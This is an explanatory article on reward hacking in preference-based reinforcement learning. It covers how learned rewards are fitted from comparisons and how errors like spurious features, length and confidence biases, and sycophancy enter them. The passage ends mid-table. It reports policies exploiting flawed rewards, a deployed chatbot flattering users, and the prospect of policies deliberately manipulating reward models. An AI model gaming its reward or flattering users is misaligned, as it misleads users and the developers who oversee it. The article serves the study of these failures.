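# Reward hacking in preference-based reinforcement learning: how learned rewards diverge from true rewards, and what regularisation can do

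## How a reward is learned from preferences and then optimised

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In an arcade game, the rules supply this number. For most of what people want done, nobody can write down a rule for the reward, though people can easily recognise a helpful answer or careful handling of a spoonful of soup. Preference-based reinforcement learning therefore fits a model of the reward to people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. The agent then trains on that model's rewards. When the agent is a language model, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

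The true reward is the score that expresses what the people concerned want. The fitted model, called the learned reward, never matches it exactly. Training makes a policy favour whatever the learned reward scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains learned reward through behaviour that is poor under the true reward. Several kinds of regulariser, which are terms or constraints in training that discourage some solutions, are meant to prevent this.

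### States, actions and return

A feeding robot and a chatbot will serve as examples. The robot has to bring food to a person's mouth with a spoon. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies this task in simulation. The chatbot has to answer a question.

At each time step the agent is in a state. For the robot, the state is the positions of its joints, the spoon and the mouth; for the chatbot, it is the prompt. The agent then takes an action, such as turning a joint or producing a reply. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. The reward $R(s,a)$ is a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

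A policy's return is the reward it collects over time, with later rewards counting for less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it as

$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over runs of the policy $\pi$. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front makes the weights add up to one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step has weight 0.1, the second 0.09, and the eleventh about 0.035.

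Adding up these weights by situation instead of by time gives the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, the share of its discounted time that the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The return is then just the average reward under that distribution:

$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Much of the theory of reward hacking relies on this second formula. Suppose the feeding robot's learned reward is badly wrong for spoon positions near the ceiling. The error is harmless as long as the spoon never goes there, but it does serious harm once the robot keeps the spoon there all the time.

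### Collecting the comparisons

Researchers were learning rewards from comparisons before deep learning, in small tasks with hand-coded features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, and later systems largely keep their design. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the learned reward.
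2. The system picks pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who prefers one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward network to all the comparisons so far, and the updated reward goes back to the first process.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare examples of the agent's behaviour because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

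Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The version most familiar from chatbots comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. Contractors first write good answers, which the model learns to imitate. Contractors then rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt. Each ranking is split into pairs (six for four replies, 36 for nine) to train a reward model. The reward model is a language model whose last layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. The datasets were small for the field, with about 13,000 prompts for imitation, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, which needs no human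 labels.

The last two steps can repeat, with people comparing replies from the newest policy. InstructGPT's training did this only to a degree, and most of the comparisons used replies from the models trained by imitation.

Training can go badly wrong if new comparisons are not collected as the policy improves. Christiano and colleagues tested a version in which every comparison came from the start of training. In Pong, a table-tennis video game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The learned reward captured only part of the game because the early clips showed how a beginner plays. As the policy improved, its occupancy measure moved away from the behaviour in those clips, and the reward network had not been trained on comparisons of anything like the new behaviour. Careless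 labelling cannot explain the failure, because in these tests a program made the comparisons using the game's real reward.

### From comparisons to scores

Turning a pile of "this one is better" judgements into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If behaviours $A$ and $B$ have learned rewards $\hat r(A)$ and $\hat r(B)$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is

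$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat r(A)}}{e^{\hat r(A)} + e^{\hat r(B)}} = \sigma\big(\hat r(A)-\hat r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For the robot, $\hat r(A)$ is the sum of the learned rewards over the steps of the clip. For the chatbot, it is the single score for a reply to a prompt. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

Fitting the reward means choosing $\hat r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, or equivalently to minimise the loss

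$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(\text{preferred}) - \hat r(\text{other})\big).$$

Suppose two replies have scores of 2 and 1. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first reply 73% of the time. If a person prefers the first reply, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If they prefer the second, it adds 1.31, and training shifts the scores towards each other. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 1, so neither the prediction nor the loss changes.

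So comparisons determine a reward only up to an added constant. In statistical terms, only reward differences are identifiable (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For a chatbot, the constant can differ between prompts, since people only compare replies to the same prompt. For a robot, a constant added at each step cancels as long as the two clips are the same length. Developers choose the constant by convention. The InstructGPT team, for instance, shifted the reward model so that the contractors' own answers scored zero on average.

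Preference data can, however, constrain the scale of the reward. Doubling the scores to 4 and 2 raises the predicted preference to 88%, which the data can contradict. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if people make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, more often when the options have similar rewards, unlimited data would reveal the size of the reward differences, whereas choices made without any mistakes would reveal only the order.

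Skalse and colleagues also show that the ambiguity remaining in the noisy case does not change which policy is best in the same environment, so the free constant is not the source of reward hacking. But their result assumes unlimited data and people whose errors follow the formula, and real training has neither. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

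### The regularised objective

With a learned reward in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy to make the expected learned reward as high as possible. Chatbot developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model that learned by imitation:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big].$$

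Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a reply, and $\beta$ a positive weight that the developer chooses. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy can be estimated by drawing many replies from the trained policy, taking the logarithm of how many times more likely each reply is under the trained policy than under the reference policy, and averaging the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if the trained policy can produce a reply that the reference policy never would.

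To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, with learned rewards of 2 and 1. The reference policy gives each reply half the time, and $\beta = 1$.

| Share of the higher-scoring reply | Expected learned reward | KL divergence (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (reference policy) | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| 73% | 1.73 | 0.11 | 1.62 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 0.37 | 1.53 |
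| 100% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 |

The best policy under this objective favours the higher-scoring reply but does not always give it. Always giving that reply scores lower on the objective than leaving the policy untrained. A smaller $\beta$ would bring the optimal probability of giving that reply closer to 100%.

Ziegler and colleagues took the idea of a KL constraint from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues and included it in the reward by subtracting $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each reply's score. One purpose they listed was to keep the policy within the range where the learned reward is valid.

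### One reply or a long run of actions

The formula above treats the whole reply as a single choice. In InstructGPT's training, the environment presents a prompt, takes one reply, returns a reward and stops. Such a one-step problem is called a contextual bandit. A language model produces its reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the reward and the KL penalty can equally be spread over the tokens. Even then, only the text so far changes between tokens, and nothing outside the reply responds to it.

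A robot's actions change which states it meets next. Suppose the feeding robot departs from its reference policy in one step out of a hundred. Over a meal of 300 steps, it has a 95% chance of departing at least once, and each departure can change the spoon's position for the steps that follow. Laidlaw and colleagues give a medical example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step leaves the patient with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Staying close in actions is equivalent to staying close in occupancy measure in a one-step task, but not in a long one. The penalty usually used for chatbots controls only the actions, so in a long task it may not keep the occupancy measure close to that of the reference policy.

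Language models can also face the robot's harder problem, for example when a model searches the web and edits files for an hour. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts training on single replies with training agents that call tools and act over many steps in a changing environment.

Robots also often lack a good reference policy. A chatbot starts as a model that already writes fluent answers, so it makes sense to keep it close to that model. The agents of Christiano and colleagues started from random networks, and a penalty for leaving a random policy would keep a robot moving almost at random. Designers of control systems have had to work around this. In *PEBBLE* (2021), the agent first explores without any reward, seeking varied states, so that the first clips people see are worth comparing. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026)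 describes a simulated robot arm whose labels come from a vision-language model (a network that takes in both images and text) instead of people, though the reward and the policy still update in turn. To test regularisers on control tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues had to construct a reference policy for each task. For traffic control, they used a common model of how humans drive.

### A flawed reward and a hacked reward

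Reward misalignment is any difference between the learned and the true reward that changes which behaviour ranks higher. For example, a learned reward for a feeding task is misaligned if it scores a spoon near the ceiling above a spoon near the mouth. Adding 100 to every score would not cause misalignment, because the ranking would stay the same.

Reward hacking is a property of a trained policy, and a misaligned reward does not always lead to it. If the policy never visits the states where the reward's ranking is wrong, its occupancy measure gives those errors no weight. The same learned reward can therefore be harmless after a short or tightly regularised training run but produce very poor behaviour after a longer one. Laidlaw and colleagues judge whether a policy's behaviour is poor by comparing its true return with that of the reference policy.

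A robot can also fail because the reinforcement learning algorithm optimised poorly, leaving a policy that scores badly even on the learned reward. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then score both with the learned reward. If the policy trained on the learned reward scores higher on that reward but lower on the true reward, the failure comes from the learned reward rather than the algorithm.

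## How errors enter the learned reward

A learned reward can be wrong before any policy trains on it. The comparisons may leave out the behaviour that would expose a mistake, or the reward network may lack information that the judges used. People may not choose as the fitted preference model assumes, and sometimes they prefer the worse reply. More comparisons would fix only some of these errors.

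### Features that accompany the reward

A spurious feature accompanies good behaviour in the training data but isn't what makes the behaviour good. Tien and colleagues were the first to study systematically how such features affect rewards learned from preferences. Besides the feeding robot, they simulated Reacher, in which a jointed arm must move its tip to a target, and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known reward function, which serves as the true reward.

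The team trained a policy on the true reward, then made it act at random for different shares of the time to get runs of varying quality. A program used the true reward to pick the better run in each pair, so the comparisons contained no human error. The team fitted a small neural network to 52,326 comparisons and tested it on 1,770 more, drawn from separate runs. They then trained policies on both the true reward and the learned one.

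| Task | Learned reward's test accuracy | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In Reacher, reinforcement learning successfully optimised the learned reward. The failing policy scored 45.0 under that reward, compared with 3.4 for the successful policy, even though its true reward was lower (−42.7 compared with −5.6).

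The failing arm folded up and spun because the learned reward favoured joint speed. The true reward depends only on the tip's distance from the target and the effort of each movement, so joint speed should not count. But in the training runs, high speed was weakly correlated with high reward, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. This weight had little effect at ordinary speeds, but when the arm spun, the speed term outweighed the rest of the learned reward. The training runs contained no spinning that fast, so no data corrected this error.

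In Feeding, the misleading feature was one that the true reward depends on. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative if the spoon is behind it. In simplified form, the true reward is $-|d|$, and the network learned something closer to $-d$. The two formulas are equal until the spoon passes the mouth, but 10 cm behind it the true reward is −10 and the learned reward is +10. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached from the front, where the two formulas rank every pair alike. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

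Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the Reacher policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number of these inputs left in. Removing them did not help in Feeding, because a relevant input caused the problem there.

Noisy labels made the policies sharply worse, although test accuracy stayed high. The simulated judges included one that chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, one that gave more weight to the later part of a run, one that skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and one that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The result for the Bradley-Terry judge is a little surprising, because the fitting formula assumes exactly that noise. With limited data, though, the noise presumably makes a spurious feature harder to rule out.

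Hiding information from the reward network did even more damage. When the feeding robot's reward network could not observe the food, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. So the robot can feed someone without that information, but the reward network needs it to learn why one run was better than another.

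In the Itch Scratching task, the team tried more data, larger networks, perfect labels, full information and no irrelevant inputs, but the robot still did not learn to scratch. Performance rose sharply only when they added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had just occurred. The network already had the contact positions and forces that define a scratch, but it had not learned to combine them.

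Accuracy on held-out comparisons did little to reveal these problems. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than rewards trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy. Held-out comparisons come from the same kind of runs as the training data, so they mostly test the reward in situations where it is already accurate.

### Surface features of text

The networks in those experiments were tiny, but reward models built on large language models also have spurious features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, the number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold type.

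Length is the best-known case, and the bias has reversed in several newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four at or near the state of the art and one older. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. A reward model that judges correctness should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often at either length. The older model did no better than chance with the short correct answers but usually chose the padded ones. Several newer models erred in the opposite direction, sometimes ranking a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust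 Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models penalised longer answers in mathematical reasoning.

Other biases remain despite the improvements. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that phrase to the correct answers cut the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. An answer's score also depended on its position in a list of options and, weakly, on how closely its style resembled that of particular language models.

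Correcting a learned reward's bias toward one feature can shift the bias to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model on a reward from which they subtracted a penalty for length. The replies became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Length, confidence and quality are correlated in the data, so a reward with a length penalty still favours other features that correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test replies can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to tell the difference.

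### A wrong model of how people choose

Even with perfect inputs, the formula used to fit the reward may misdescribe how people choose. It usually assumes that they compare clips by summed reward, known as partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that people judge by something closer to regret, which is how far a clip's choices fell short of the best available ones.

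Write $V^*(s)$ for the value of state $s$, the return that the best policy would collect from there on. For a clip that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$ in an environment without chance events,

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t, \qquad \text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big).$$

Suppose a vehicle loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will split evenly. The first clip ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$. The second ends seven steps away and has a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$. Putting the difference in regret into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% preference for the first clip, which is surely closer to what people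 would say.

Experiments with people support this. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers the rewards of a delivery game and asked which of two paths they preferred. Without further instruction, regret fitted their answers better than partial return did. Teaching people to calculate one quantity or the other could shift their answers. But when the researchers taught people to use partial return in one game and tested them in another, partial return still fitted their answers less well than regret fitted those of untrained people.

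A developer who assumes that people judge clips by partial return, when they in fact judge by regret, learns the optimal advantage $A^*$ and mistakes it for the reward. A clip's regret is the sum of the return lost by the action at each step. The negative of the loss at a single step is $A^*(s,a)$, which is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, minus $V^*(s)$, the return from acting optimally from the start. It is zero for the best action and negative for every other. Because regret is a sum over steps, fitting a sum of per-step scores to choices based on regret recovers $A^*$.

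Knox and colleagues find that this mistake often does little harm. A policy that maximises the total of $A^*$ takes an action with $A^* = 0$ at every step, and these are exactly the best actions under the true reward. Learning can even be faster, because the penalty for a bad action arrives immediately. This may explain why the partial-return formula has worked so well despite describing people's preferences poorly.

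Errors in fitting the learned scores can make an agent never finish a task or finish it too soon. Comparisons don't determine the constant added to every score, which is harmless in a task that never ends but matters when the agent can choose when to finish. If the learned scores around some loop add up to +0.1 instead of zero or less, a policy can gain by circling forever. If every loop adds up to a negative number, the policy will end the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including clips that continue past the end of the task, where every further step earns zero. For a chatbot trained on single replies, each clip is one step long, and both models of choice lead to the same training procedure.

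### Means mistaken for ends

People also choose things for what they lead to, so a choice alone does not show whether someone values the thing itself or its consequences. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

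They construct an environment with three states to show how much this can matter. The agent waits in a common state, where the reward is 0, until a chance event lets it move to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state. Here $M = 20$ and the average wait is 100 steps. Suppose the learned reward is right everywhere except at the stepping stone, where it is +1 because people like seeing the agent get there.

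| Policy | Average true reward per step | Average learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving on to the goal | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay on the stepping stone | −1.00 | 1.00 |

A full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points of true reward, or 21 of learned reward. Staying on the stepping stone earns a learned reward of 1 at every step, so a policy trained on the learned reward stays there. No policy does worse under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if the prize is large enough and the wait is long enough.

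Ordinary reward learning can produce a mixture of reward and value, or even value alone. Suppose people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. If they compare two one-step clips that start in the same state, the starting reward cancels and their choice depends only on the values of the two end states. A learner that assumes partial return, meaning that people judge only by the rewards in a clip, attributes the choice to the rewards of those end states. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if such comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, even with unlimited data. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

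This is consistent with Knox and colleagues' result, even though the judges in the two papers think in much the same way, because the learned rewards score different things. Marklund and colleagues learn a score for each state, so the agent can collect the stepping stone's value again at every step it stays there. The optimal advantage, which Knox and colleagues study, scores an action in a state. Staying on the stepping stone has a negative advantage because it loses a point and delays the prize. A reward that scores actions is therefore safer here, at least when the fit is accurate.

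It is unclear how often real tasks resemble the three-state one. The failure requires a reward that the agent cannot collect often and an intermediate state on the way to it where the agent can stay. Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the mixture to be too strict for real settings, and their proof of severe failure covers only this environment.

### Judges who prefer agreement

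With chatbots, the judges may favour a reply for a reason the developers would reject, such as its agreement with the user. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how judges' preference for replies that agree with the user becomes a reward for agreement.

When a prompt contains a false belief, some possible replies agree with it and others correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can change the gap between the two groups' average scores. For each such pair, let $P$ be the share of judges who choose the agreeing reply. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the judges, the agreeing reply's learned score minus the correcting reply's is $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. Averaging this difference over all such pairs gives the gap in average reward. If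 judges choose agreement 60% of the time in every pair, the learned reward scores agreeing replies 0.41 higher on average.

The learned reward can favour correction even when agreement wins most of the pairs, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, where the correction is far better. The average log-odds for agreement is then −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

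Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions where the model ranked the correct answer first when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models ranked it above the correct one between 24% and 63% of the time. The newer models mostly did better than the older one, but one of them still ranked the wrong answer higher 58% of the time. Fein and colleagues could not remove this bias with the simple correction that reduced length bias, because it also made the models less likely to favour agreement with users who were right.

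Judges may reward agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. Other influences on judges can enter the learned reward in the same way, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines one that does not depend on agreement with the user.

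One case fits the conjecture but does not prove it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts and can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

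The checks before release had mostly looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update, as one would expect if the trial measured much the same thing as the thumbs ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release and went ahead with the update. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of users, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

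A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reported that the company's models, from GPT-5.1 on, had increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. According to a summary by The Deep Feed (2026), a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had scored replies with creature metaphors above equivalent replies without them. That personality accounted for 2.5% of traffic but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to other replies when the models' outputs were included in later training data. GPT-4o's users may really have liked its flattery, but the creature metaphors look more like a spurious feature, a by-product of rewarding something else.

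### Which errors more data would remove

Suppose a developer could collect ten or a thousand times as many comparisons, with the same kinds of clips or replies, the same judges and the same formula.

| Source of error | Would more of the same data remove it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes by judges | Yes | They average out |
| A chance correlation in a small sample | Yes, perhaps slowly | Counterexamples accumulate |
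| Two features that never come apart in the data | No | Every comparison fits both |
| Information hidden from the reward network | No | The network cannot learn what it cannot observe |
| A wrong formula for how people choose | No | The fit settles on advantage or value instead of reward |
| A bias that judges share | No | The fit reproduces the bias more exactly |

Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to differ in the errors that more data would remove, so disagreement among the models can reveal those errors. But several models can easily share the errors that more data would not remove.

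Some cases are hard to classify. The feeding robot's signed distance belongs in the third row if no run ever passes behind the head, and in the second if a few do. The Reacher data contained some evidence that joint speed was irrelevant, since removing the irrelevant inputs also slightly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons, but 52,326 comparisons were not enough to stop the arm from spinning. Adding a few hundred clips of fast, useless spinning might have helped more than another 50,000 comparisons of the usual kind.

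## How optimisation exploits the errors

The spinning Reacher arm was trained with a learned reward that was accurate on held-out comparisons. Behaviour can score highly because it is good or because the reward overestimates it. The training algorithm uses only the score, so it reinforces both kinds of behaviour.

### Selecting on noise

The mildest kind of error is random noise. Suppose a chatbot generates several replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest learned reward (best-of-n sampling). Each reply's learned reward is $X+Z$, where $X$ is its true reward and $Z$ is noise independent of $X$. Let both be normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance.

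Suppose the chosen reply scores 4. $X$ and $Z$ have the same distribution and we observe only their sum, so each has an expected value of 2. On average, half of the apparent gain is true reward and the other half is error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a formula that also covers unequal variances. With both means at zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] \;=\; c\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

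The fraction of the gain that is real is the slope of the best straight line for predicting $X$ from $X+Z$, which is their covariance divided by the variance of $X+Z$. Independent noise adds nothing to the covariance, so the covariance equals the variance of $X$. For normal variables, the line gives the exact average of $X$ at each value of $X+Z$. Three-quarters of the gain is real if the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, and a quarter is real if the noise has three times the variance.

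The table applies the equal-variance case to best-of-n. The figures are averages over many prompts, in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Replies drawn | Learned reward of chosen reply | True reward of chosen reply | Highest true reward among the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The learned reward is twice the true reward in every row, so a developer who took it at face value would expect too much. But the true reward still rises from row to row. The fraction in the formula is positive however large the noise is, so a higher learned reward always means a higher true reward on average.

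On a single prompt, the true reward can change much less smoothly as optimisation increases. Gao and colleagues show this with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a large reward model's score, the gold reward, in place of the true reward. Of 10 replies, the one with the highest learned reward was "A sponge", with a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 by the same measure was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold reward was back up to 0.55.

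Noise need not be independent of the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study true rewards and errors that are jointly normal but correlated. Write $V_T$ for the variance of the true reward, $V_E$ for the variance of the error and $C$ for their covariance. Among options whose learned reward exceeds a high threshold $m$, the average true reward is approximately

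$$\frac{V_T+C}{V_T+V_E+2C}\,m.$$

When the true reward varies more than the error, $V_T+C$ must be positive, so the true reward keeps rising as the threshold rises, even though the correlation between learned and true reward among the top options shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. If the error varies more than the true reward and is strongly negatively correlated with it, $V_T+C$ can be negative, and then the true reward falls as soon as the threshold starts to rise.

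The true reward does not rise and then fall in either case, because jointly normal variables are related by a straight line. Gao and colleagues did measure a rise and fall, and concluded that either the noise was of a different kind or another mechanism was responsible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that noise with occasional enormous values can make selection harmful.

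### Four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

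The regressional effect occurs with any imperfect measure, because selecting for high scores also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Height helps, so the team should be better than one picked at random, but its players will be less exceptional at basketball than they are in height.

In the extremal effect, optimisation pushes the measure beyond the range where people observed its relationship with the goal. Suppose longer answers are always better in the training data, and the reward model learns to reward length. Training a policy on that reward can then lengthen its answers past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where trained policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones. The feeding robot failed in the same way once the spoon passed the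 mouth.

Length also illustrates the causal effect. Suppose informative answers tend to be longer, but length itself does not make an answer better. Among answers that people write naturally, the longer ones will then be better on average. Padding adds length without adding information, so once answers are padded, length no longer reliably predicts quality, even at ordinary lengths. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to pad. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that the model would have written anyway, so it should be less prone to this problem.

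The adversarial effect requires a second agent with its own goals. In the standard example, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In reward learning, the second agent would be a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they had measured might no longer hold once models could.

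These effects do different amounts of damage. Gao and colleagues expected the causal effect to behave much like the regressional one in their experiments, wasting some of the optimisation without reversing its benefits. They attributed the decline in gold reward mainly to the extremal effect. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Someone who knows how noisy a measure is can correct for the noise by shrinking each score towards the average. A relationship that changes sharply outside the data is harder to anticipate and has no comparable correction.

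### Leaving the data

Reinforcement learning usually reaches extreme behaviour in small steps. The policy varies its behaviour at random, and some of the variations fall just outside the recorded data. The reward network scores these variations too, but the scores may be too high or too low. Training makes the high-scoring variations more common, so the policy's ordinary behaviour moves slightly away from the recorded data, and its next random variations go further still. This loop adds no information about the true reward unless someone collects new comparisons.

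Suppose the feeding robot's spoon starts 4 cm in front of the mouth, and each round of training moves it 2 cm in whichever direction has the higher learned reward. As before, the learned reward is $-d$ and the true reward is $-|d|$.

| Round | Position of spoon | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 cm in front | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | 2 cm in front | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
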